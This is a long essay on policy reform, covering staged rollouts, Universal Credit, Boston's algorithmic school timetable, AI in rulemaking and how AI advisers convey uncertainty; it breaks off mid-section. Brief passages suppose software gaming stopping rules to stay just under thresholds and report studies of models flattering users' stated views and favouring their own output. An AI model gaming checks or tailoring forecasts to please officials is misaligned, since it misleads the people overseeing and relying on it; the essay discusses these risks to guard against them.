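### When half a reform is worse than none

A staged reform can cause severe harm before it is complete. *The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) analyses a reform that frees some prices and leaves others fixed. Suppose a steel mill may charge private builders any price but must charge state factories £100 a tonne. After other costs, a tonne of steel is worth £200 to a factory and £120 to a builder. The builder offers £110, so the mill sells to the builder, which wastes £80 a tonne. This would not happen under the old plan, which required the mill to supply the factory, or with all prices free, because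 the factory would outbid the builder.

Murphy and colleagues use this model to explain why partial reform failed in Russia but worked in China, where the state kept enforcing deliveries to its factories. Shleifer and Vishny later applied the argument for fast reform in Russia's privatisation.

A published schedule can itself cause shortages. If wheat sells for £10 a sack today and the government will let the price rise to £13 next month, a farmer who can store a sack for £1 gains £2 by waiting. Shops run out, and voters conclude that the reform has failed. *Should price reform proceed gradually or in a "big bang?"* treats this combination of shortages and impatient voters as a strong argument against freeing prices in steps.

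The people who gain from the first step may also block the next one. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, describes managers of state firms who got oil and gas at subsidised prices and sold it abroad at world prices. They had every reason to support free trade and oppose free prices at home. Hellman grouped the post-communist countries by how far they had reformed:

| Extent of reform | Fall in output, 1989 to 1994 | Rise in inequality (Gini index) |
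|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 19% | 18% |
| High intermediate | 35% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 43% | 53% |
| Slow | 28% | 30% |

The countries in the middle did worst on both measures, as the argument predicts. Hellman concedes that the figures cannot prove causation. Several of the advanced reformers were also closer to Western markets and started from better positions.

Hellman also looked at six countries that had voted out reforming governments, and found only two slight reversals in their reform scores. This is reassuring for anyone who fears a backlash, but it also means officials should not count on the next election to undo a mistake.

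Gradual reform suits cases where the first step is informative, the halfway state is bearable and nobody gains enough from that state to block the remaining steps. Sudden reform is better when the halfway state is worse than both the old system and the completed reform, and there is good reason to expect the whole package to work. Both approaches are at their worst when a package does harm if only partly carried out and nobody understands it.

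A government can often avoid this choice by applying the whole package to some people first, instead of applying part of it to everyone. Under the benefit schedule, 2,000 households get the complete new rule. This would not work for steel prices, because mills would sell wherever the price was higher.

### Universal Credit

Britain divided people in this way when it introduced Universal Credit, a single monthly payment that replaces six benefits for working-age people. According to the public spending watchdog's report *Rolling out Universal Credit* (National Audit Office, 2018), the government announced Universal Credit in 2010 and planned to move eight million households onto it by October 2017. But the Department for Work and Pensions struggled with its management, contractors and software, and the government restarted the programme in 2013.

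The department then ran two versions. The first used the existing software and initially took mainly single, childless, unemployed people with no housing costs. It cost £837 million, and the department did not plan to reuse most of its systems. Staff meanwhile built the second, a full online version, which opened in five to ten jobcentres a month from May 2016 and in about 55 a month from October 2017.

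By March 2018 only about a tenth of the expected claimants were on Universal Credit, and the staged rollout had already exposed several wrong assumptions. The department had expected 90 per cent of claimants to prove their identity online, but only 38 per cent managed it. It had also expected most people to have enough money to last until the first payment, but 60 per cent of new claimants needed an advance. In response, the government removed a seven-day waiting period and offered larger advances, and the department built a website where landlords could confirm rents. Under the original timetable, nearly everyone would have moved onto the benefit before these changes were made.

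Staging did not prevent harm, partly because the department considered 74 per cent of payments on time good enough to speed up the rollout. In 2017 it paid about 113,000 new claims late, a quarter of the total, with an average delay of four weeks. The Independent's *Government attacked over catalogue of errors in universal credit rollout* reports that 40 per cent of those paid late between January and October waited about 11 weeks or more in total.

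The department also did not measure hardship. Councils, landlords and charities told auditors about rent arrears and growing demand at food banks, but the department held that hardship should not occur because claimants could get advances. Its own survey, published in June 2018, found that four in ten claimants were in financial difficulty. The survey had no comparison group, so nobody can say how many would have been in difficulty anyway.

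The problem recurred at a later stage. In 2022 the department used 1,848 claimants to test its procedure for moving people off the old benefits. In its plans, it assumed that 3 per cent of households sent a notice would not claim Universal Credit. The National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024) reports that by December 2023 the figure was 21 per cent, or 31,500 households, all of which lost their old benefit. Some may no longer have qualified, but others thought the notice did not apply to them or that the department would move them automatically.

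The test had shown that people on tax credits were less likely to claim than others, but the department did not revise its plans until November 2023, seven months after the national rollout began. People had three months to respond to a notice, and the department planned to build up to 91,000 notices a month. At that rate it would send another 273,000 before it knew how many people had responded to the first month's notices. If 21 per cent of those households did not claim, about 57,000 would lose their benefit. The department was reassured by the small number of complaints, although people who don't understand a notice are unlikely to complain about it. A committee of the UK Parliament replied that 20 complaints did not prove that all was well.

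The department also lost the means to measure progress towards its main aim of getting more people into work. Among single people who claimed in early 2018, those on Universal Credit were two percentage points more likely to have worked within six months than similar people on the old unemployment benefit. For single parents the difference was five points. After 2018 too few people were starting claims for the old benefits for a comparison to be possible. Keeping a random group on the old benefits would have solved this, although it would have been hard to justify to anyone in the group who was worse off.

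Between 2018 and 2023 the estimated cost of the programme rose from £2.0 billion to £2.9 billion, and the planned finish slipped from 2022 to 2028. Much of that delay came from the government's decision to save money by postponing the move of 600,000 people with disabilities or health conditions, who on average would have received more under Universal Credit. The government later brought the move forward, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Universal Credit* gives the end of 2025 as the new date for sending notices. The running cost per claim fell from £699 in 2018 to £301 in early 2020, against a target of £173, according to Civil Service World's *Universal Credit claims could cost DWP as much as the benefits*.

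The programme was also meant to reduce fraud and error. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions Overview 2024-25* (2025) puts benefit overpayments at £9.5 billion that year, about two-thirds of it in Universal Credit, but this does not show how much the old benefits would have overpaid. The new system did cope with a surge that nobody had planned for, taking 2.4 million new claims in less than three months of the 2020 pandemic. The department concluded that the old benefits could not have provided support so promptly. However, it had to relax some checks to handle the claims, and fraud and error increased.

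### Keeping the way back open

In 2014 auditors warned that Universal Credit had no backup plan (ITPro, *Universal Credit backup plan "non-existent", warns watchdog*). Four years later they concluded that the department had no realistic choice but to continue, although only a tenth of claimants had moved. By then 12,000 staff were using the new system, and jobcentres had reorganised around it. The cost of going back depends on how much the organisation has changed as well as how many people have moved, so the benefit schedule's £100 per household is probably too low for the later steps.

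Running the old and new systems side by side keeps a return possible only if the old one still works. The benefit office would have to keep collecting annual incomes, which the new rule does not use, to calculate payments under the old rule. It would also need staff who remember the old procedure. Officials can test this at the second step by returning 200 households to the old rule and checking whether they get the right payment on time.

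A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so supporters have to win a vote to keep it. Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the city centre in January 2006, in a trial that ended automatically after seven months. Traffic fell by about a fifth, and most of the lost traffic returned when the charge lapsed, which was good evidence that the charge had caused the fall. The city's voters then approved the charge, and it came back permanently in 2007.

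Sunset clauses often fail to end the policies they apply to. The American tax cuts of 2001 were due to expire after 2010. By then people had arranged their affairs around the lower rates, and letting them lapse would have felt like a tax rise. Congress extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent.

Any rule gets harder to reverse once people have adapted to it. Suppose the new housing benefit makes 550,000 households better off and 450,000 worse off. At the start, bringing back the old rule would only disappoint the households that gained. Two years later, some of them have signed leases they could not have afforded under the old rule, and they could lose their homes if it returned. The households that lost out would get their old payments back, but not the savings they had spent or the flats they had left.

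Officials can reduce resistance to reversing a change by promising compensation in advance. Britain topped up payments for people it moved to Universal Credit so that they were no worse off at first, but they could lose this protection if their circumstances changed. A similar promise to people who would lose out from a reversal would raise its cost but make them less likely to block it.

### When an AI system adjusts the rule as it runs

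So far the rule has stayed the same between steps. Suppose the software is also allowed to change the benefit formula every week to reduce rent arrears. A change in the formula takes three months to affect arrears, so 13 versions will have been in use by the time the first one's results appear, and officials will not know which version caused them.

The same delay affects the software. If it raises payments by 1 per cent in each week that arrears are too high, it will have raised them by 14 per cent before the effect of the first increase shows up in its data, when 3 per cent might have been enough. It may then cut payments for just as long. Landlords may also learn that payments rise when tenants fall behind, which would give them a reason to report arrears sooner.

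Limiting the size of each change does not limit the total change. Cuts of 1 per cent a week add up to 41 per cent in a year, although no single cut would alarm anyone. If the software has access to the stopping rules, it may also find formulas that keep every measure just below its threshold while doing harm that nobody measures. In Santiago, bus drivers skipped stops to meet their targets, and software could find similar tricks much faster.

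Officials can reduce these risks by limiting how far the formula may move from the version they approved, and by requiring at least four months between changes. They should keep one random group on the approved version and another on the old rule, and track some measures that the software never receives. Paz argues that the most important effects of a rule may appear long after it begins, so these groups should stay in place for years.

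The halt control must not depend on the software to work, and officials need to decide beforehand what happens when someone uses it. The safest choice is to return to the latest version of the formula that completed a full waiting period without triggering a stopping rule. If the software changes the formula every week, no version will be in place long enough to qualify.

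## Deciding who may approve the change

Pilots and stopping rules can show officials whether the new housing benefit works, but they cannot settle who is entitled to impose it on a million households. Santiago's buses failed even though an elected government had approved them, and a headteacher who proved that setting every family's bedtime would end lateness would still have no right to set it. Boston's attempt to change its school timetable in 2017 shows what can happen when a city has good reason to think a change will work and assumes that it is also entitled to impose it.

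### Boston's school timetable

Most of Boston's schools still started at the times the city had set in 1990. The policy then was to rotate schools among 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 starts every five years, but nobody enforced it. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) found that elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, and that poorer high school students tended to start earlier than others. Because one bus served several schools each morning, changing the times meant redrawing the bus routes, which staff did by hand.

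The three researchers, from MIT, won a city competition to design better bus routes. Their routes needed 530 buses instead of 650. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

The team then helped the district choose new start times. The aims were to let teenagers sleep later, get young children home before dark, protect special education, distribute the desirable start times more fairly and cut costs. The program adjusted the times of a few schools while holding the rest fixed, and repeated this with different schools until no such change improved the result.

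Staff and researchers consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and employees, partly through 17 community meetings. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved a reform that put students' health first. The district then published each school's new start time, nine months before the change. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, that 84 per cent of schools would start at a different time, some by two hours or more. Under the old timetable, white students were the only group who most commonly started between 8 and 9, and just 39 per cent of them did. Under the new timetable, about 54 per cent of students in every major racial and ethnic group would start then.

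Some families learned that a child who started at 9:30 would start at 7:15. Others would have to manage three different bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, about 80 testified against the plan, and five city councillors asked for a delay. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed it, because poorer households are less able to rearrange their day. The district withdrew the timetable on 22 December, giving up the fairer spread of times and a saving of up to $15 million a year. It kept the bus routes, and *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the district used the routing algorithm for a second year.

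### Why families rejected it

Joi Ito, who directed MIT's Media Lab at the time, first sided with the protesters and co-signed a newspaper article that blamed the city's political process. After meeting the researchers, he concluded in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the city had explained a good plan badly. The researchers showed him a photograph in which nearly all the protesters were white, although white families made up only about 15 per cent of the school population. Families who stood to gain probably paid less attention. The Boston Globe later published a simulation that let readers trade off cost, parents' preferences and students' health, and Ito thinks it would have helped to have this from the start.

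A better explanation might have won over some bystanders, but a parent whose six-year-old would have to be at school by 7:15 already understood that part of the plan. Bertsimas told K-12 Dive that when a change hurts your own children, "it is hard to see the big picture". But parents may see the big picture and still think the plan is too hard on their own family.

Goodman suggests that the program may have had the wrong objective, and that the team could have rerun it with more weight on stability. Suppose that plan A saves $15 million a year and moves the average school by 60 minutes, while plan B saves $8 million and moves it by 15. Let *w* be what the city would give up, in millions of dollars a year, to avoid one minute of average change. The plans then score

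$$A = 15 - 60w, \qquad B = 8 - 15w$$

and B is better if *w* is above 7/45, or about $156,000 a minute. No algorithm can calculate *w*, because it depends on how much disruption the people of Boston would accept for the money. An average also hides the schools that move by two hours, so the city might want a limit on how far any one school can move. The school district in *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) asked for small changes from its current times, shared out evenly.

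But Goodman points out that more stability would have meant less equity, since the existing times favoured families who were already better off. The team also couldn't simply have given parents what they wanted. Bertsimas and colleagues found that raising parents' satisfaction even slightly required many more buses, and that parents disagreed about the best time even within a single school. Fewer families answered the survey at schools with many disadvantaged students, so the district knew less about the families it most wanted to help.

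A third explanation is that the plan imposed losses nobody had agreed to bear. The consultation covered the aims, and the committee approved them, before families could see who would lose. The civil rights groups' objection fits this explanation best. Some schools would have finished at 1:30, when a cleaner with a fixed shift may be unable to collect a child, while an office worker can leave early or pay a childminder. A timetable that distributed start times equally could therefore still be hardest on poor families.

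The bus routes help to choose between these explanations. The same researchers designed them, also using an algorithm, but rides didn't get longer on average and few families had to reorganise their day. So dislike of algorithms can't have been the main reason for the protest, and the size of the losses probably was. Giving stability more weight would have made those losses smaller, but somebody would still have had to decide how large a loss was acceptable, and for whom.

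San Francisco later handled that decision differently. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that Delarue, Martin and a colleague helped the city change start times at all 133 of its schools in 2021. Officials used interactive tools to compare thousands of reasonable timetables, and the one they chose saved more than $5 million in bus costs, according to the Darden School of Business. In *Surprise?* (2023), a survey of the city's families, average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. The average was 3.41 for Asian families and 2.98 for African American ones.

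This is encouraging, but California had passed a law requiring later school starts from 2022, so San Francisco's families could not expect to keep every old start time by protesting. *Optimization Meets Participation* goes further for school zones by letting the people affected help choose the constraints before the computer generates any solutions, so they discover early which of their demands are incompatible.

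### AI in laws and regulations

Boston's parents knew that an algorithm had produced the timetable, but people affected by a regulation often cannot find out whether AI helped write it. In a summary carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling says that US federal agencies are using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it for particular rules, so anyone who wants to challenge improper use in court cannot tell which rules to challenge.

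The best-documented attempt to apply AI to a whole body of rules is SweetREX, a tool from DOGE, the cost-cutting team President Trump set up in 2025. DOGE presented it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development that summer. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* uses documents obtained by the campaign group Democracy Forward to describe the plan. The tool would read all the department's regulations and recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each one. Lawyers would review the recommendations and staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made the proposed deletions "the default case", and anyone who disagreed had to enter a reason in a spreadsheet.

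DOGE claimed that the tool would cut rulemaking time by at least 90 per cent. It estimated that people take about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 public comments, and that the tool would reduce this to 2.4 hours. If the 36 hours are staff time, each comment gets about 1.3 seconds. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the work often took weeks. Nobody outside the department knows whether it changed any rule because of SweetREX, and its public list of AI uses does not include the tool.

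Other agencies use AI to analyse public comments on proposed rules. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposal, and that the Department of Transportation uses it to sort comments by topic and mood. Former officials warn that courts may overturn the resulting rules. The law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, which is hard when a decision relies on an AI system's judgement that nobody can trace.

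In Congress, AI-drafted text adds work for the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting that congressional staff and outside groups now send the office text from Claude and ChatGPT. An anonymous adviser to the office said its lawyers spend more time fixing these drafts than writing the bills from scratch would take. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials, but nobody has published a measurement of the time spent.

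The office was already busy, preparing 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, almost three times as many as members introduced. At that rate, its present 78 attorneys would each handle about 390 bills in two years, besides amendments. Requests in 2025 were 72 per cent higher than two years earlier, according to Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’*, though AI may not be the cause. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the backlog as part of a much longer decline in Congress's ability to make policy. The office has hired many attorneys since 2019, but average experience among its attorneys has fallen by 22 per cent, and inexperienced lawyers are probably less likely to notice a subtle error in fluent text.

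AI may be safer when it has a fixed standard to apply. In January 2026 a group of House Republicans used an AI tool called the Byrd Bot to prepare $1.6 trillion of spending and tax cuts, as Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports. The tool looks for provisions that satisfy the Senate's Byrd Rule, which requires everything in certain bills to affect the budget. An expert can check each provision against the rule, and the politicians still have to defend the cuts.

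### When approval is only a signature

In most of these cases a person gives the final approval. Whether that person really decides depends on how much they have to review, how much time they have and what happens to proposals they never reach.

Suppose a tool recommends deleting 1,000 provisions and is wrong about 100 of them. Carefully checking each recommendation takes two hours and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, and reviewers never block a sound deletion. With 200 hours, they can check 100 recommendations. About 10 of those will be mistakes, and the reviewers will catch about 8.

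| Reviewers' time | What happens to a provision nobody checks | Mistaken deletions | Sound deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | The department deletes it | 92 | 900 |
| 200 hours | The department keeps it | 2 | 90 |
| 2,000 hours | No provision goes unchecked | 20 | 900 |

The default matters only when reviewers don't have enough time. If they have a tenth of the time they need, it decides what happens to nine provisions in ten. If the tool then recommended 2,000 deletions with the same accuracy and reviewers got no extra hours, mistaken deletions under the first default would rise from 92 to 192. Volumes of this order are realistic. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports a federal plan that targets 702 rules, although nothing indicates that AI selected them.

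SweetREX's instructions further favoured deletion, since staff could agree to a deletion by doing nothing but had to write an explanation to save a rule. This default may partly correct the usual bias, because outdated rules survive when nobody has time to remove them. In the table, keeping every unchecked provision leaves 810 sound deletions undone. A sunset clause also makes removal the default, but the legislature that passes it chooses that default itself and knows years ahead which rule will expire and when. At the housing department, the tool's promoters proposed the default for every regulation at once.

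American agencies must also normally invite public comments before they repeal a rule, and courts can strike down a repeal, so a careless approval can still be caught. But AI can weaken these later safeguards too. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) cites a survey in which almost all of 52 government offices said that comments had led to substantive changes in their rules. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, which was a sign that the sender had something at stake. Now anyone can produce thousands with AI. Even before generative AI, investigators found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated. If agencies respond by discounting all comments, people with relevant knowledge will stop sending them.

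Reviewers can save time by checking a sample first. Suppose they check 50 of the 1,000 deletions at random and return the whole batch if they find a mistake. A batch with one wrong deletion in ten would pass about 1.5 per cent of the time, and a batch with one in a hundred would pass about 67 per cent of the time. The check takes 100 hours, and whoever submitted a poor batch has to fix it. The House drafting office could similarly return an AI-written bill at the first serious error instead of rewriting it.

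A department can also test its reviewers by including some proposals with known faults. If the reviewers approve most of these, their approval of the others is little evidence that those proposals are sound. The department should then give them more time or fewer proposals, and make sure that rejecting a proposal takes no more effort than approving it.

### Handing decisions to AI

In December 2026 Maggy Krell, a Democrat in California's State Assembly, announced a constitutional amendment to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) reports that legislators could still use AI for research and analysis, but a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgement in making it. The amendment would need a two-thirds majority in both houses and then the voters' approval.

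Krell did not explain how anyone would show that AI had replaced a person's judgement. Suppose a legislator asks a language model for five versions of a tenancy bill and picks one after ten minutes. She made the choice, but she may not know how the other four would have affected tenants. The law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that a ban must be precise about what it forbids and to whom. He also worries that legislators who depend on AI may never learn to write laws, which would make the dependence harder to end.

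Another law professor, Cary Coglianese, also worries that legislators will stop thinking problems through, but points out that people have biases and limitations too. Lobbyists already write bills that legislators adopt with few changes, and AI could reduce mistakes. This is a good argument for allowing AI drafts but a weaker one for trusting them, because legislators also need to read the bills lobbyists write.

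Nick Caputo, who studies the governance of AI, is more hopeful and thinks AI could make government easier to scrutinise. Broughel objects that the reasons an agency publishes may not be the ones it acted on, so AI may just produce better-looking justifications. Caputo replies that Congress, the courts and the public could themselves use AI to examine agencies' decisions. That would help only if they had access to the agency's data and earlier drafts, as Santiago's discarded fleet estimates show.

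A government could try to let AI systems complete tasks, such as finding the shortest bus route, but not govern people. That distinction is useful but hard to apply to institutions. Boston's program was completing a task when it searched for timetables, but its weights determined whose children would get up before dawn. An official can separate the two by letting the AI system search freely while people with public authority set the weights and limits and approve the actual list of who gains and who loses. Bertsimas and Delarue later took a similar view of their own methods in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*. They offered optimised plans as a baseline for judging current and new policies, and did not expect a school district to adopt one directly and in full.

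People who favour delegating more can point to central banks and other expert bodies, which already make decisions on behalf of governments. A legislature creates a central bank by law, gives it a limited job and can change that law. Delegation to an AI system would need the same conditions, but the legislature could not in practice change the arrangement if nobody still knew how to do the work without the system.

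### What a majority vote settles

A vote does not by itself settle who has the authority to approve a change, because a majority shows only that more people prefer the proposal to the other options on the ballot. In Democratic AI, for example, players chose an AI-designed rule over most of its rivals, which does not show that they would have chosen it over rules they weren't offered. In some votes, an AI system may also have decided which options people were offered.

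Suppose three districts of equal size share a budget of £99 million, and each votes for whichever plan gives it more money.

| Vote | Current shares (£ million) | Proposed shares (£ million) | Districts in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33, 33, 33 | 50, 49, 0 | First and second |
| Second | 50, 49, 0 | 79, 10, 10 | First and third |
| Third | 79, 10, 10 | 33, 33, 33 | Second and third |

Suppose three districts are voting on how to divide a sum of money. Each new proposal beats the previous one by two to one, and after three votes the districts are back at the division they started with. Whoever decides when to stop voting therefore decides the result. An AI system that can predict votes could find a majority for almost any division, including one that leaves a district with nothing. The official who approves the change should ask who chose the alternatives, and let opponents put at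 least one of their own on the ballot.

A majority can also approve a change that does more harm than good. If 600 families each gain £100 from a new timetable and 400 each lose £500, the plan would easily win a vote, although the losses exceed the gains by £140,000. Constitutions protect some rights from majorities for this reason, and an AI system's forecast of a large total benefit does not justify setting those rights aside. But if everyone had to consent, any family could block any change and keep Boston's unfair 1990 timetable in place for ever, even though nobody had voted for its effects.

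A vote therefore carries most weight when the people affected can take part, know what they stand to lose and can reverse the decision later. It also helps if those who gain compensate those who lose. Boston expected to save up to $15 million a year. If a place in before-school or after-school care cost $3,000, the full $15 million would have paid for 5,000 places. The city could have offered these to the families with the hardest new hours before asking anyone to approve the timetable.

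## How an AI adviser should state what it cannot predict

Whoever approves a new rule has to rely on a forecast of its effects, often a single number. Before the US Congress voted on health reform in March 2010, the Congressional Budget Office forecast that it would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The result depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would respond, but the office gave no range.

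In *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) uses "incredible" literally, to mean not believable. He calls forecasts like the budget office's conventional certitude, because people agree to treat the number as true without good evidence that it is. In what he calls duelling certitudes, experts reach exact but contradictory answers from different assumptions. In the 1990s, for example, one study found that treating cocaine users was the best way to spend money on drug control, and another found that intercepting the drug near its source was. A committee that Manski chaired concluded that neither study was a sound basis for policy. He also criticises wishful extrapolation, such as assuming that Kenya's government would get the same results from contract teachers as a charity did.

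### Ranges that show what each assumption adds

Manski's alternative is to start with the weakest assumptions, report the range of outcomes they allow, and then show how each further assumption narrows it. Stronger assumptions also make the conclusion less believable, a trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*.

Suppose a city rents out 1,000 cheap flats a year by lottery. Households enter a separate draw for each building, and only 60 per cent accept the first flat they are offered. Each refusal leaves a flat empty for about a month. An AI system proposes a single form on which households rank all the buildings. Last year the city allowed 1,000 households to choose between the form and the old draws. Of the 600 who chose the form, 480 accepted their first offer, compared with 200 of the 400 who kept to the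 old draws.

The city wants to know how many would accept if everybody had to use the form. It has no data on how the 400 would have behaved with it, so the answer depends on what the adviser assumes about them:

| Assumption about the 400 | Acceptance if everyone uses the form |
|---|---|
| None | 48% to 88% |
| They would be no more willing to accept than the 600 | 48% to 80% |
| In addition, the form would make none of them less likely to accept | 68% to 80% |
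| They would behave exactly like the 600 | 80% |

Without any assumptions, any number of the 400 might accept, so the total lies between 480 and 880. If the 400 are no keener than the volunteers, at most 80 per cent of them would accept, which lowers the top of the range to 800. If the form deters nobody, at least the 200 who accepted anyway would accept again, which raises the bottom to 680.

An official who saw only the 80 per cent figure would think the form was clearly better than the old draws. The table shows that this conclusion depends on the assumption that the form puts nobody off, but whether it puts people off is most of what the city wants to find out. The assumption could easily be false, since people who read badly may rank buildings they don't want.

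Asking more households to choose between the form and the old draws would not help much. With 100,000 households and the same percentages, the range without assumptions would still run from 48 to 88 per cent. A larger sample reduces the error from chance, which is about 3 percentage points either way here, but it does not show how people who avoided the form would use it. The city can learn that only by choosing at random who uses the form.

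Manski observes that some scientists are comfortable with ranges of this kind, but many others insist on single numbers. An AI system that has learned from their reports may well do the same.

### How well language models convey doubt

An adviser's ranges are useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 80 of every 100 events that it gives an 80 per cent chance should happen. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training. Later training to make it a helpful assistant raised the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

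Newer models may be better calibrated, and Vivalt found that they gave wider ranges for experimental effects that turned out harder to predict. But calibration on exam questions, or even on experiments, doesn't guarantee calibrated predictions of how people will respond to a new institution. Calibration is also not enough. If 30 per cent of a city's reforms succeed, an adviser that gives every reform a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the city choose between them.

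Readers may misjudge a model's accuracy even when its internal confidence is a good guide to it. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), compared models' internal confidence with how far people trusted their answers. People overestimated the models' accuracy from the usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better. A 40-page report on a housing lottery may therefore persuade officials more than a one-page report, even if it is no more likely to be right.

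The wording of doubt matters too. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. Some people accepted wrong answers despite the warning.

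A model's forecast may also be biased towards what an official wants to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that a user who suggested a wrong answer could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 27 per cent. Training on human ratings was probably part of the cause, because people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Those models are now old, but an official can easily test a current one by asking about the same proposal in two separate conversations, once as a supporter and once as an opponent. If the forecast changes, the official's stated position has influenced it.

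An AI system's opinion of its own work is an even worse guide. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) found that models rated their own text above text that human judges considered equally good, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more.

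A designer would be a poor judge of its own design even without this bias. If an AI system overlooked landlords when it designed a housing benefit, it will probably overlook them again when it assesses the design. People, or a system from another developer, should assess the design alongside rival ones without knowing who produced each. The rivals should include the present rule.

### What developers ask of their models

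Two leading developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good judgement over strict rules, while OpenAI's Model Spec is more like a rulebook in which some rules outrank others. The OpenAI rules described here are from the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the changes include a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises.

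Anthropic and OpenAI give their models similar guidance on uncertainty. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express doubt whenever this would, or should, change what the user does, and express it more explicitly when the stakes are high. OpenAI also ranks the possible results from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

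The ranking does not settle when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse one result is than another. Suppose a confident answer is worth 10 if right and −20 if wrong, and a hedged answer is worth 8 or −5. If *p* is the chance of being right, confidence is better when

$$10p - 20(1-p) > 8p - 5(1-p)$$

which means when *p* is above 88 per cent. If a confident mistake would cost 200 because people would lose their homes, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. Few forecasts of a behavioural response can meet that.

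In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI also tells models to express doubt in ordinary language and to avoid percentages unless somebody asks for them, so an official who wants numbers should ask. The rule on expressing uncertainty is a guideline, the lowest level of authority, which the context of a conversation can override. A department that builds a tool to produce one-line recommendations could remove the expressions of doubt without meaning to.

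OpenAI gives much more authority to its rule on side effects, which no user or developer can override. Under this rule, a model should prefer steps that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption, including to people other than the user. Before an irreversible step, it should consider a backup or a trial run. Anthropic asks Claude to keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour, and to raise concerns or decline a task rather than take drastic action on its own.

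Rules about irreversible actions mainly cover what a model does itself. An AI system that recommends abolishing a housing lottery takes no such action, so it could follow the rules and still give reckless advice. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring models to be open about the possible side effects of their advice as well as their actions.

The companies differ most on how a model should treat existing arrangements. Anthropic describes Claude as a newcomer to a world it will often fail to understand, and asks it to respect what it inherits and not casually remake it, which is close to Chesterton's advice about the fence. OpenAI has no equivalent passage in its rules on side effects, but it says a model should never try to benefit humanity directly unless somebody instructs it to. The model should therefore not redesign a city's housing just because it has concluded that the city would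 be better off. Anthropic's approach depends on the model recognising which arrangements matter, while OpenAI's depends on the official giving sensible instructions.

OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, and Anthropic says Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the ideals in its constitution. An official should therefore treat these documents as a list of things to ask for and check.

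### What a statement of limits should contain

When an AI system recommends a redesign, it should also provide a short statement of limits covering these points:

1. What somebody has proved, with the conditions. "Strategy-proof" should come with the fact that it covers one person acting alone.
2. What is only a forecast, and how wide the range is. Numbers are better than words here. David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of United Nations climate reports often took "very likely", which the reports define as above 90 per cent, to mean something much lower.
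3. Which assumptions carry the result. The adviser should show how the forecast changes when it drops each one, as in the table for the flats.
4. Which responses it did not model. This list can never be complete, but it tells officials where to look first. In California it could have included traders who booked power in a loop.
5. What would show that the advice was wrong, with a number and a date.
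6. The smallest test that could change the decision and that the government could undo, including what the test would miss.

The AI system should state its recommendation first, so that someone who stops reading early still learns what permission it is asking for.

### One recommendation, rewritten

An overconfident adviser might write this about the city's flats:

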